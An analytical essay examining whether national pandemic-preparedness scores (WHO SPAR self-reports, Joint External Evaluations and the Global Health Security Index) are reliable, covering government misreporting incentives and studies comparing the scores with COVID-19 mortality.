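The UN Statistics Division describes a "long-term upward trend" in global capacities between 2015 and 2024, but the published average fell from 76 to 64. A change in the average would mean little either way, because the 2015 figure comes from the questionnaire and the 2024 figure from a different tool. WHO advises caution about such comparisons in its data notes, *International Health Regulations (2005) SPAR second edition (IHR SPAR 2021- )*, and acknowledges that states interpret the questions differently.

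Comparisons within one instrument are safer. Governments reported an 18-point gain between 2010 and 2015, a 4-point gain between 2018 and 2020, and no overall gain between 2021 and 2024. In the last period, reported scores fell for seven capacities, including surveillance and laboratories, rose for four, and stayed level for four.

### When the average moves and the countries don't

Even within one edition, the average depends on which countries report. WHO takes a simple average of the scores from countries that submitted a form, so Samoa counts as much as China. In 2021, 184 countries reported, according to the US public health agency CDC. That was 11 fewer than in 2024.

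The Western Pacific's regional average rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 66% in 2023, almost entirely because the set of reporting states changed. Twenty-two states reported in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 26 in 2023, and most of those that reported in only some years were small islands with low scores. The 18 states that reported every year averaged 71% in 2021 and 72% in both later years.

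WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) notes that Indonesia moved to the Western Pacific Region in May 2025. This will soon cause another break in the regional averages, because those that include Indonesia are not comparable with earlier ones.

Individual countries' scores can also change implausibly fast. Vanuatu's fell from 74% to 54% in one year, and Tonga's rose from 55% to 70%. A 20-point change is equivalent to moving one full level on every indicator. A cyclone or the loss of a few key staff could do serious damage in a small country, but it would hardly affect everything from legislation to food safety equally. It seems more likely that a new official read the questions more strictly.

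### The latest scores

The most recent world average, for 2024, is 64%. Surveillance was the highest-scoring capacity, at 80%, and laboratories averaged 70%. Chemical events scored lowest, at 53%, just below the legal capacity at 55%.

The UN groups countries by level of development rather than by income. Developed regions averaged 77%, developing regions 59% and the least developed countries 49%.

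| Region or group | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Northern America | 75 | 76 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 75 | 74 |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 71 | 72 |
| Central and Southern Asia | 62 | 64 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 65 | 62 |
| Oceania | 61 | 57 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 48 | 49 |
| Landlocked developing countries | 56 | 54 |
| Small island developing states | 58 | 57 |

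WHO groups countries into regions differently, and its 2024 regional averages were 74% for Europe, 66% for the Western Pacific, 64% for the Americas and 50% for Africa.

The 80% for surveillance corresponds to Level 4, at which national and district authorities apply the guidelines but local clinics may not, so it falls short of detection "in all areas". Level 5 includes the local level but also requires regular review of the system, which the annex does not require for surveillance. Neither level matches the legal duty, so a government cannot tell from its score whether it complies.

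Governments also rate their surveillance much higher than the workforce needed to carry it out, which scored only 59% on average. That is close to Level 3, at which a country has suitable staff at national and district level but not locally. Both ratings can be accurate, because the surveillance indicators mostly concern guidelines, procedures and reporting. Many countries therefore seem to have issued rules without having enough trained people to apply them.

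For the 2025 round, 191 of the 197 parties (97%) submitted reports. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* that WHO's report to the May 2026 World Health Assembly gave this participation rate but no trends in the capacities themselves. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked at the Assembly which capacities had improved that year. In late April, WHO's web page for countries' reports, *State Party Self-Assessment Annual Reporting Tool (SPAR)*, still showed those for 2024. The UN's 2026 tables also stop at 2024, so the world average for the 2025 round remains unclear.

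### Reasons to score high and reasons to score low

Governments have several reasons to overstate their capacities. Countries have been legally required to have these capacities for a decade or more, WHO publishes each country's scores, and the officials who fill in the form may be assessing their own work. A high score is also useful publicity. A WHO news item that Ethiopanorama republished described Ethiopia's 2024 score of 69% as an achievement that put the country above a global average of 57%. The final global average was 64%. Ethiopia submitted its report a month before the deadline, so the 57% figure may have covered only the countries that had reported by then.

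But a poor country also has reasons to look needy. At the May 2026 Assembly, Togo's delegates proudly presented a plan to meet the minimum requirements of the IHR, according to the People's Health Movement (2026), a network of health activists. Developing countries repeatedly asked for money there. A low score supports such a request and carries little risk for a government, since the IHR attach no penalty to it. Once the money arrives, the incentive reverses, because the government and the donor both want to show that it worked. A country that receives aid therefore benefits most from scores that start low and rise steadily, so a rising score after a grant is weak evidence that the grant built any capacity.

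These incentives affect the gap between rich and poor countries in different ways. If all governments exaggerate by about the same amount, the 28-point gap between the developed regions and the least developed countries is roughly right, but every country is less prepared than it reports. If rich countries overstate their scores while poor ones understate theirs to attract aid, the reported gap is too wide. We cannot tell which is happening from the scores alone. Visiting experts' grades in many of the same areas provide a partial check.

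When a rich country reports a weakness, the admission is fairly credible because the country gains no aid by making it. A very high score from any country is harder to interpret. The Republic of Korea's 99% for 2024 may be accurate, but it leaves almost no room to record improvement or to distinguish a very good system from one that merely meets all the written criteria.

A government can also misreport its capacity in good faith. A ministry learns how well its districts detect outbreaks largely through reports from those districts. If a district reports no unusual illness, there may have been none, or its clinics may have missed it, and officials in the capital will find it hard to tell which. The countries with the worst surveillance therefore have the least information for assessing it.

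SPAR is probably most useful when read one indicator at a time, for things that somebody could verify. A country that falsely reported that it can run genetic tests or has a courier system for samples would be embarrassed if a visiting laboratory scientist noticed. A claim to have "appropriate human resources" in all relevant sectors is much harder to check. The surveillance levels record whether guidelines are in use and reports arrive weekly, but a country can meet both conditions and still take two months to notice an outbreak.

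## What visiting experts find

In early 2015, with Ebola spreading in West Africa, WHO's regional offices sent teams to see whether other countries could cope if the disease reached them. The visits also provided a check on governments' own reports. In the Eastern Mediterranean region, 84% of the countries assessed had reported contingency plans for their airports, ports and land crossings, but the teams found such plans in only 30%. All the countries assessed had reported a committee linking the ministries involved in the IHR, but the teams found one in only 25%.

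Bell, Tappero and colleagues (2017), who give these figures in *Joint External Evaluation*, point out that the teams used a checklist written for Ebola, which had a different purpose from the yearly questionnaire. That might explain part of the difference in contingency plans, but it is a weaker explanation for the difference in committees, because a country either has a committee or doesn't. The Joint External Evaluation (JEE) followed a year later.

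### From the request to the action plan

A JEE takes place only if the government asks for one. The government then scores itself with the same tool that the visitors will use. The visitors read this self-assessment before they arrive, along with other material such as reviews of the country's veterinary services. *Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity*, a study of South Sudan's evaluation, reports that 25 people from the ministries of health, justice, wildlife, petroleum and others spent five days on the self-assessment there in October 2017.

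The visit lasts about a week. Vanuatu's team in June 2025 had 11 experts from nine countries and eight organisations, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities of Vanuatu*. The team that went to Papua New Guinea in August 2026 included people from Tonga's health ministry, New Zealand's Defence Force and Singapore's centre for infectious diseases. The experts review each indicator with national officials, examine documents, and tour sites on a programme the host has organised. The two sides then agree on a single score for each indicator.

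The host government reviews the draft report before WHO publishes the final version on its website. WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool* (2022) requires the report to set three to five priority actions for each of the 19 technical areas, or 57 to 95 in total. The government should then turn them into a costed National Action Plan for Health Security and invite another team after four or five years.

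### What a score means

The current edition of the tool, the third, has 56 indicators in 19 technical areas.

| Group | Technical areas |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Legal instruments; financing; IHR coordination; antimicrobial resistance; diseases that pass from animals to people; food safety; biosafety and biosecurity; immunisation |
| Detect | Laboratories; surveillance; human resources |
| Respond | Emergency management; links between health and security authorities; health services; infection control; risk communication |
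| Other | Borders; chemical events; radiation emergencies |

Each indicator gets a score from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). The levels are cumulative, as in SPAR. At Level 2 the country has begun to build the capacity, and at Level 3 it has the capacity but no secure way of paying for it. Level 4 requires a secure funding source and a place in the national health plan. Level 5 also requires the country to be helping at least one other country with the same capacity.

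The scores therefore combine how well a capacity works with how long it is likely to last. A laboratory that runs perfectly on a foreign grant would normally get a 3. That score understates its chance of identifying a virus next month, but fairly reflects the risk that it won't be able to in five years, especially after the recent cuts in health aid.

Eritrea's evaluation took place in August 2025. WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities of Eritrea* credits the country with free health care in all six regions, consistently high immunisation coverage, and community health workers and "barefoot doctors" who extend services across the country. The evaluators consider this community network a vital platform for surveillance. This finding identifies who is in place to notice an outbreak, but not how quickly they have noticed past ones.

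The evaluators score laboratory testing and the transport of samples separately. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compiled the results of 96 countries evaluated between 2016 and 2019. The average score was 3.6 for testing for priority diseases and 3.1 for getting samples to a laboratory, so Cameroon's weakness in transport is a common one.

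Most scores are low. *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation* (Gupta, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018) covers the first 55 countries with published results. The median score was below 4 on 43 of the 48 indicators then in use. It was below 4 on 46 indicators in Africa and on seven in Europe and the Americas. Laboratory testing for priority diseases and symptom-based surveillance were among the strongest indicators, so detection scored higher than most other capacities.

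### Which countries have not volunteered

By the end of August 2026, 130 WHO member states, about two-thirds of the membership, had received a total of 196 missions, according to WHO's *Papua New Guinea conducts its first Joint External Evaluation* (2026). Most of the extra missions were repeat visits, but a few countries received more than one team for other reasons. For example, WHO's list of missions, *Joint External Evaluation*, shows visits to Aden and Sanaa in 2023, which were separate because rival authorities govern the two halves of Yemen.

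All 47 countries in WHO's African region have had at least one evaluation, compared with a little over half of WHO's other members. When Gupta and colleagues collected their data in early 2018, nine of the 87 countries in Europe and the Americas had taken part. Low- and lower-middle-income countries made up 69% of all participants at that time, compared with 43% of WHO's members. They made up 56% of the larger group that Lee and colleagues studied. Some rich countries have returned for repeat evaluations, as Qatar and the United States did in 2024 and the Republic of Korea did in 2025.

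A rich country may skip a Joint External Evaluation (JEE) without having anything to hide. It doesn't need the donors a JEE might attract, and members of the European Union have their own preparedness assessment. The Netherlands combined the two assessments, as the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, describes in *Combined Joint External Evaluation (JEE) and Public Health Emergency Preparedness Assessment (PHEPA)*.

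Because rich countries are underrepresented, the average JEE score is lower than a true world average would be. Self-selection may also push the average up, because a government that invites foreigners to publish its weaknesses is probably more open than one that doesn't, and perhaps better organised too. Gupta and colleagues compared participants with non-participants in the same region on population, income, health spending and other measures, and found only two significant differences. But some of these comparisons were unlikely to detect even large differences. In the Western Pacific, the median population was about 15 million among the five participants and half a million among the 22 non-participants, yet this difference was not statistically significant. Small island countries such as Tonga, Samoa and Vanuatu have since held evaluations.

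Africa is now the only region where voluntary participation can't skew the results, because every country has taken part. Elsewhere, researchers who want complete coverage need another source. The Global Health Security Index, a separate rating of countries' preparedness, draws on JEE reports where they exist and on its own data for the rest, according to the GHS Index's *Building on the Joint External Evaluation Process*.

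### How far experts and governments agree

Early comparisons found a large gap between governments' scores for themselves and the experts' scores. Tsai and Turbat (2020), in *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations*, compared the JEE scores of 74 countries with the yes/no questionnaires that governments had filled in for 2016 and 2017, dividing the questionnaire percentages by 20 to put them on a five-point scale. They report that the experts scored countries 1 to 1.5 points lower than governments scored themselves, but the average gaps in individual areas vary more than that. For surveillance, governments gave themselves the equivalent of 4.4 in 2016 and the experts gave 3.3. For human resources, the figures were 3.2 and 2.9, and this was the only area without a significant difference in either year.

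Tsai and Turbat wanted to know whether governments were exaggerating on purpose. They reasoned that a free press and public scrutiny would keep self-reports honest, so freer countries should have smaller gaps. They took civil liberties ratings from Freedom House, which grades countries' political freedom, and split the countries into those with above-average gaps and those with below-average gaps.

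The raw comparison went against their hypothesis. Countries with strong civil liberties made up 30% of the countries with large gaps but only 6% of those with small ones. Free countries also tend to be rich, so the two researchers ran a regression that included the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Countries with higher human development had about three times the odds of a large gap (odds ratio 3.18, 95% confidence interval 1.71 to 5.93). The odds ratio for civil liberties was 0.69 (0.30 to 1.57), which is compatible with a substantial effect in either direction or no effect.

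Tsai and Turbat write in their abstract that civil liberties "do play a role", but their regression doesn't establish this. They mention some unfree countries that gave themselves 100% on more than four-fifths of the items year after year, despite low development and few health workers. Those scores are hard to believe, but a handful of such governments can't explain a gap that was generally wider among richer and freer countries. Tsai and Turbat suggest that experts in rich countries interpreted the indicators in their own way.

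The score conversion may also explain part of the result. The questionnaire ran from 0 to 100%, which becomes 0 to 5, while the JEE runs from 1 to 5. Suppose a government and the visitors agree that a country has a fraction *x* of full capacity. The converted self-score is then 5*x* and the JEE score is 1 + 4*x*, so the "gap" (self-score minus JEE score) is *x* − 1. This is −0.6 for a country at 40% of capacity and −0.1 for one at 90%, so the stronger country appears to exaggerate by half a point more even though neither exaggerates. This would push rich countries into the group with large gaps, and it also means that the true average gap was somewhat larger than the published one.

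SPAR, which replaced the questionnaire, has five levels much like the JEE's. Lee and colleagues matched 15 areas across the two instruments, using SPAR scores for 2019. The table below shows eight of these areas, with the JEE averages multiplied by 20 to convert them to percentages.

| Area | Governments' average (%) | Experts' average (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination between ministries | 65 | 55 | 0.67 |
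| Response at borders | 52 | 44 | 0.77 |
| Emergency planning | 55 | 48 | 0.78 |
| Transport of samples | 66 | 61 | 0.76 |
| Surveillance | 70 | 68 | 0.66 |
| Laboratory testing | 73 | 73 | 0.62 |
| Human resources | 56 | 56 | 0.51 |
| Radiation emergencies | 47 | 46 | 0.79 |

Across all 15 areas, governments scored themselves about 3.5 points higher than the experts did, which is less than a fifth of a level. The experts' average for surveillance is nearly the same as in the earlier study (3.4 compared with 3.3), while governments' average fell from 88% to 70%. The two studies cover different sets of countries, but most of the original gap seems to have come from the questionnaire and disappeared when it was dropped.

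Governments and experts can agree on the average score without agreeing on how countries rank, and vice versa. For human resources, their averages were the same, but the correlation between their scores was the lowest of any area, so many governments must have scored themselves too high and others too low by the experts' standard. For borders, governments scored themselves eight points higher than the experts did, but the two sides ranked countries similarly. A high correlation is no evidence against exaggeration, because it would be perfect if every government added ten points to the experts' score.

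Overall SPAR and JEE scores correlate at 0.92, much more strongly than the scores for any single area. Averaging many indicators removes a lot of noise, and most of what remains is the difference between rich and poor countries, which any reasonable measure would pick up. On surveillance alone, the correlation is 0.66, so the experts' scores account for less than half of the variation in governments' own scores. A country's overall SPAR score is therefore a decent guide to its overall JEE score, but its self-reported surveillance score could easily be a level away from the one visiting experts would give.

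The figures also give little sign that rich countries overstate their capacities while poor ones understate theirs. High-income countries scored 87% on SPAR and the equivalent of 80% on the JEE, while low-income countries scored 45% and 41%. The gap between rich and poor is about 42 points on SPAR and 40 on the JEE. If governments were distorting their scores in opposite directions, visiting experts should have found a much smaller gap.

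This evidence is weaker because the two sets of scores are not independent. The visitors start from the host's own scores and then negotiate with the people who wrote them. The evaluations also influence the self-reports, because most of them came before the 2019 SPAR reports, and an official with a published JEE score has every reason to copy it into the form. Tsai and Turbat found that self-reported scores had already fallen in every area between 2016 and 2017, and they suggest that governments were adjusting to the visitors' standards or expected the visitors to expose inflated scores. If so, that would be a real achievement for the JEE, but it would also make the later agreement between the scores weaker evidence that either instrument is accurate.

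Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*, compared the wording of the SPAR and JEE indicators. They matched 23 of SPAR's 24 indicators to indicators in the JEE, 13 directly and 10 closely. The exception was access to essential health services, which no JEE indicator covered explicitly. They described the result as "a high level of correlation", but they didn't compare any countries' scores, so the result doesn't show whether the two instruments score countries similarly.

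The mapping shows that SPAR had no equivalent to the JEE indicators on analysing surveillance data, using electronic reporting tools, running a national network of laboratories or controlling laboratory quality. Where both covered a subject, the JEE often required more. For example, one SPAR indicator on communicating with the public corresponded to five in the JEE. WHO has since revised both instruments and closed the two laboratory gaps in SPAR.

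### Three outbreaks that followed an evaluation

Officials and visiting experts can agree with each other and still be wrong about how a country will perform. In *Validating Joint External Evaluation reports with the quality of outbreak response*, Garfield, Bartee and Mayigane (2019) made what they describe as the first attempt to check Joint External Evaluation (JEE) reports against how countries responded to real outbreaks. They chose Ethiopia, Nigeria and Madagascar, each of which had a large outbreak after its evaluation and later had its response reviewed. For each country, three reviewers independently compared the scores and comments in the JEE report with the strengths and weaknesses found in the outbreak review, and rated the agreement on each relevant indicator as low, medium or high.

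Garfield and colleagues found a high level of agreement overall between countries' scores and their performance. The countries generally did somewhat better than their scores suggested, which Garfield and colleagues attribute partly to the evaluations. Officials who had just learned where their country was weak asked for international help sooner.

Madagascar's case makes this plausible. It completed its JEE two months before the 2017 plague outbreak, according to WHO's *After action review (AAR) results plague response in Madagascar* (2021). Two months is too short to build a laboratory network, but a ministry can still remember which gaps the visiting experts pointed out. After the outbreak, the ministry reviewed its response, trained community health workers and strengthened local networks. The next season had a tenth as many cases. WHO credits the improvements, though a milder season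 would probably have followed such an exceptionally bad one anyway.

The study is encouraging but small. Three countries are too few to show whether countries with higher scores respond better than those with lower scores, which is what most people want to learn from a score. The reviewers were also fairly likely to find agreement, because both kinds of document tend to list weaknesses that nearly every poor country has, such as poor coordination and a lack of trained staff. Garfield worked at CDC, and Bartee co-wrote Bell and colleagues' account of how the JEE came about, so the study wasn't a test by outsiders. It also looked at how well countries responded, not at whether a JEE can predict how soon they notice an outbreak.

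Gupta and colleagues also tried to validate the JEE by comparing their 55 countries' overall scores with other national measures. The scores correlated strongly with life expectancy (0.84) and income per person (0.81), and they concluded that the JEE probably measures public health capacity accurately. But the number of paved roads in a country would also correlate with life expectancy. Among the 23 African countries, where differences in wealth are smaller, the correlation fell to 0.34 for life expectancy and 0.17 for income, and neither was statistically significant. Only child mortality still had a clear relationship with the scores (−0.59). Correlations normally weaken somewhat when countries resemble each other, but comparisons between similar countries are where a JEE score would have to provide information that national income doesn't.

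### Negotiated scores and paper plans

Because the two sides must agree on every score, a determined host has room to bargain. Visitors who want the government to act on their advice have some reason to accept a 3 instead of a 2. The published report contains only the agreed score, so readers can't see what the government first claimed or how far the visitors moved it. The low median scores suggest that hosts don't get everything they want, although a poor country about to approach donors may not want a high score.

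WHO's main safeguard is to require documentary evidence for every answer. This makes it harder for a country to claim a surveillance guideline that doesn't exist. It does less to show whether clinics use the guideline, and it favours capacities that produce documents. Site visits could correct for this, but the host country organises them.

A country can reach Level 4 on the legal instruments indicator through paperwork. A government reaches Level 2 by listing its relevant laws, Level 3 by analysing them and filling the gaps in the health sector, and Level 4 by doing the same for all sectors. Laws are an extreme case because they are themselves documents, but the recommendations to Papua New Guinea in 2026 have a similar emphasis. Of the eight key recommendations, six are for an authority, a law, a plan or a formal procedure, and two are for better basic services and more immunisation.

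Defenders of the JEE can reply that countries have to write a procedure before they can follow it, and that the top level requires them to have tested and exercised their capacities. Some of the benefit may also come from the meetings rather than the scores. WHO's *Voluntary Joint External Evaluations (JEE) prompt much needed multisectoral dialogues* (2021) quotes participants from one country who had believed their ministries coordinated excellently until the self-evaluation showed them otherwise. WHO chose the quotation, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Stowell and Garfield (2021), in *How can we strengthen the Joint External Evaluation?*, argued after COVID-19 that the JEE's purpose and limitations needed re-examining, but they credited it with making it normal for countries to examine and report their weaknesses openly. That is a considerable change from 2014, when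 many governments ignored WHO's questions about their capacities.

### What happens to the recommendations

A list of up to 95 priority actions is of little use to a government that can't pay for them. WHO says that evaluations bring in money. It reports that capacity and risk assessments "catalysed" about US$68.5 million from the Pandemic Fund in 2025 for 12 of the 19 eligible countries in the Western Pacific, an average of under US$6 million each. Papua New Guinea was one of the 12, but it didn't have its first JEE until August 2026, so its grant must have rested on other evidence. A JEE may well strengthen an application without deciding the outcome.

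Sierra Leone is the usual example of a country that acted on its evaluation, which it held in 2016 after its Ebola epidemic. It carried out an action plan from 2018 to 2021. *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*, written by people who took part, reports that the country's capacities improved over that period but that many other countries have struggled to use the same tools. Sierra Leone had a recent epidemic and the attention of donors, so other countries may not easily repeat its success.

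The Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of governments that promotes these capacities, has a target that requires a set JEE score in at least five technical areas. Its *Where are we now?* reports that the number of countries meeting the target rose from 32 in 2017 to 58 in 2023. Some of that increase must have come from more countries having a JEE score at all.

Repeat evaluations should give a better answer, but they are infrequent. Cameroon had its second in November 2025 and Madagascar in October 2025, each eight years after its first. By then WHO had moved from the first edition of the tool, with 48 indicators, to the third, with 56, so even these two countries can't simply subtract their old scores from their new ones.

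## Whether capacity scores predicted results in the COVID-19 pandemic

If capacity scores measure readiness, countries with higher scores should have had fewer COVID-19 deaths than similar countries with lower scores, and should have found their first cases sooner. Researchers could check this because nearly every government had filled in the SPAR form shortly before the pandemic, and almost 100 countries had held a Joint External Evaluation (JEE). Early on, many researchers found no relationship, and some found more deaths in countries rated as better prepared. Later studies that corrected for uncounted deaths and for age found some benefit from preparedness, but its size depends heavily on whose estimates of deaths they used.

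### Nine studies of self-reported scores

In *Learning from COVID-19*, Santalucia, Sorrentino and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on SPAR scores and COVID-19 published between January 2020 and April 2024. They found nine studies and concluded that higher scores generally went with fewer cases and deaths, with some exceptions.

The nine results in Santalucia and colleagues' table are more mixed than that. Four fit the conclusion. Wong and colleagues found fewer cases per person in higher-scoring countries during the first 30 days. Duong and colleagues found fewer cases and deaths per million up to June 2020, and Yuan found a similar pattern that faded over time. Chen and colleagues found that a new lineage of the virus displaced older ones slightly less in higher-scoring countries.

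Three studies do not fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues compared five countries and saw no clear relationship between capacity scores and results, and Saengtabtim and colleagues found no direct link in Asia and the Pacific. Kachali and colleagues found that better-ranked countries reported more deaths in the 60 days after their first death. The remaining two studies didn't really test whether scores predicted results. Satria, Tsai and Turbat (2022), in *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control*, related deaths among confirmed cases to changes in countries' scores during 2020, and Hassan and colleagues described Lebanon's capacities without measuring outcomes.

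The size of the effects is hard to judge from the review. Santalucia and colleagues did not pool the results, and the only coefficient in their table is Chen's, −0.001 for the spread of the new lineage. That estimate equals the upper limit of its confidence interval (−0.016 to −0.001), which suggests a misprint.

The reviewers rated all nine studies as high quality, meaning that each scored above 75% on an eight-question checklist. The questions include whether the researchers measured outcomes reliably and dealt with other factors that could explain the results. The Lebanese study received this rating even though it had no outcome measure, so the ratings are little help in deciding which of the conflicting results to believe.

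### What Satria and Tsai found in 80 countries

A more detailed study of SPAR scores came out the same month as the review. Satria and Tsai (2025), in *Why do International Health Regulations self-assessment capacities (SPAR) scores not predict COVID-19*, looked at the 80 countries with complete 2021 data. They averaged each country's scores on 13 SPAR capacities, excluding chemical events and radiation emergencies, and compared the average with a "resilience score" adapted from a Bloomberg ranking.

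The resilience score has 12 items, four in each of three parts. Satria and Tsai gave a country one point for each item on which it did better than the average of the 80 countries. They ran each regression twice, first with SPAR alone and then with ratings of government effectiveness and civil liberties added.

| Part of the resilience score | Items | SPAR coefficient alone | SPAR coefficient with the two ratings added (95% interval) |
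|---|---|---|---|
| Reopening | Vaccination; lockdown severity; time spent at home; openness to travel | 0.02 | 0.01 (−0.003 to 0.02) |
| COVID status | Infections caused by each case; deaths per confirmed case; tests per case; share of tests positive | 0.02 | 0.01 (−0.005 to 0.02) |
| Quality of life | Happiness; peacefulness; economic growth; human development | 0.03 | 0.02 (0.006 to 0.04) |
| Total (0 to 12) | All 12 | 0.07 | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.06) |

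A coefficient of 0.07 means that a country with 20 more points on SPAR, or one full level on every indicator, scored 1.4 points higher on resilience. With the two ratings added, the difference falls to 0.8 points. Government effectiveness accounts for most of the drop, since civil liberties had almost no association with the total. Effective governments tend to have both higher SPAR scores and better results, so part of what looks like the benefit of preparedness is probably the benefit of being well governed. (The abstract gives the adjusted coefficient as 0.03, but the table of results has 0.04.)

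The paper's title says that SPAR scores do not predict "control outcomes", yet the regression shows a statistically significant association. The two are consistent because Satria and Tsai use "control outcomes" to mean the state of the epidemic itself, which the COVID status part is supposed to capture. After the adjustment, SPAR is significantly associated only with quality of life, not with COVID status. Satria and Tsai conclude that SPAR neglects the social side of a pandemic, and they propose a new indicator for whether governments discuss priorities with the public before a crisis.

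This conclusion seems doubtful. Human development, peacefulness and happiness change slowly, so the quality of life part mostly describes what countries were like before the virus arrived. Rich and stable countries have higher SPAR scores and would have scored well on these items in any year.

COVID status is also a poor measure of an epidemic. The share of tests that are positive is the inverse of tests per case, so a country that tested heavily could earn two points for it. It could earn a third because testing finds mild cases, which lowers the number of deaths per confirmed case. No item measures deaths per person. The adjusted interval for this part reaches 0.02, the same as the coefficient before adjustment, so the study can't rule out that SPAR scores mattered as much as they first appeared to.

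### Expert scores and an outside ranking

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index ranks 195 countries. Two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published it in October 2019. Its researchers score countries from 0 to 100 using public information, and governments do not fill in or negotiate the scores. The index has six categories: prevention, detection, response, health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment". The last category covers factors such as government effectiveness, infrastructure and public confidence in the government, most of which are not core capacities under the IHR.

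The United States ranked first on the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, with 83.5 points, but then had one of the worst epidemics among rich countries. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) tested whether it was an exception by comparing countries' GHS Index and Joint External Evaluation (JEE) scores with their reported COVID-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million, with a correlation of 0.37 for the JEE and 0.31 for the GHS Index.

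Age explained much of this association. When Haider and colleagues included the share of people aged 65 and over in a regression, each additional percentage point in that share was associated with about 10% more deaths, and the JEE score was no longer associated with deaths (a rate ratio of 0.99 per point, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.02). Adjusting for age therefore removed the apparent harm from preparedness but did not show a benefit.

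*Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* also reports that JEE scores had little predictive value for COVID-19 in 96 countries. Higher scores were associated with better results for other infectious diseases. The JEE may capture readiness for familiar diseases, but poor countries have both lower scores and more deaths from such diseases, so wealth could produce the same pattern.

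### How better counting can make a country look worse

Haider and colleagues used reported deaths. A country with good laboratories reports more of its deaths, so it can look worse than a country that misses most of its own. This error, called surveillance bias, skews the results against finding that preparedness helps.

Suppose two countries each have 10 million people and 20,000 COVID-19 deaths. Country A has a high preparedness score and records 90% of the deaths, while Country B has a low score and records 20%. Country A also has an older population.

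| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True deaths | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Recorded deaths | 18,000 | 4,000 |
| Recorded deaths per million people | 1,800 | 400 |
| Deaths expected from the population's ages | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| True deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Country A, the prepared country, did four and a half times worse than Country B on recorded deaths, but the two were equal on true deaths. After adjusting for age, Country A lost fewer people than expected, while Country B lost twice as many as expected. Changing the measure therefore reversed the ranking, even though the epidemic was the same.

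The invented percentages are plausible. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compared reported figures with estimated totals for 2020 and 2021. High-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. For infections, the figures were 28% and 0.45%. Even among countries with similar incomes, a 10% higher GHS Index score was associated with an 11% higher share of deaths reported, and a 10% higher JEE score with a 16% higher share.

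### What excess deaths and age adjustment change

Excess mortality avoids some of this bias. It is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number that would normally have occurred, so a country needs to record deaths but not whether the people who died had COVID-19.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, combined excess mortality with an adjustment for age in 183 countries. For each country they calculated:

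- Expected deaths = the sum, over all age groups, of the US COVID-19 death rate at that age × the country's population of that age.
- Mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ expected deaths.

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the GHS Index and excess mortality was 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality for their age structure. With income held constant, each additional five points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, which is fairly large relative to the world average of 1.79.

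The result depends, however, on excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When Ledesma and colleagues substituted estimates from WHO or The Economist, the association with the overall index disappeared. The institute's estimates for low-scoring countries are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that WHO and The Economist rely more on reported deaths, in which case their estimates may again reflect surveillance bias. But the institute had to model excess deaths for almost every country in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, because so few of them have usable death records. If its model predicts high mortality from features that low-scoring countries share, some of the correlation comes from the model. Three of the paper's eight authors also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

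Ledesma and colleagues (2024) show each correction separately, for the period before most countries had vaccines. The table gives the difference in death rates associated with a 10% higher score, with income held constant.

| Deaths used | GHS Index, day 100 | GHS Index, day 300 | JEE, day 100 | JEE, day 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | +3% | +9% | +1% | +6% |
| Estimated total | −7% | −1% | −13% | −8% |
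| Estimated total, adjusted for age | −16% | −10% | −19% | −15% |

Only the differences in the bottom row are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the index's figure for day 300 barely is. Finding these differences requires correcting for both missed deaths and age. These estimates of total deaths also come from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, so the 2024 study isn't independent confirmation of the 2023 one.

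Another approach is to leave out countries with poor death records. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, using 59 countries with complete monthly data from 2015 to 2024. They expressed excess deaths as a share of each country's normal deaths, which partly adjusts for age because older populations have more deaths in a normal year. Countries with higher GHS Index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association was not clear after that.

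When Jang and colleagues separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the association weakened and was no longer significant in most years. They think the index mainly reflects how developed a country is. This makes it hard to use the score to compare countries of similar wealth, a weakness that also appeared in the JEE scores of African countries. But dividing 59 countries into two groups makes a moderate effect hard to detect, so it is too early to say that preparedness adds no predictive value beyond wealth.

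The correlation between scores and deaths also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. European countries record most of their deaths, so better counting is unlikely to explain a change this large. The virus may have reached some high-scoring countries first. Studies whose data stopped by July 2020, including Haider's and four of the nine in the SPAR review, are therefore weak evidence about the pandemic as a whole.

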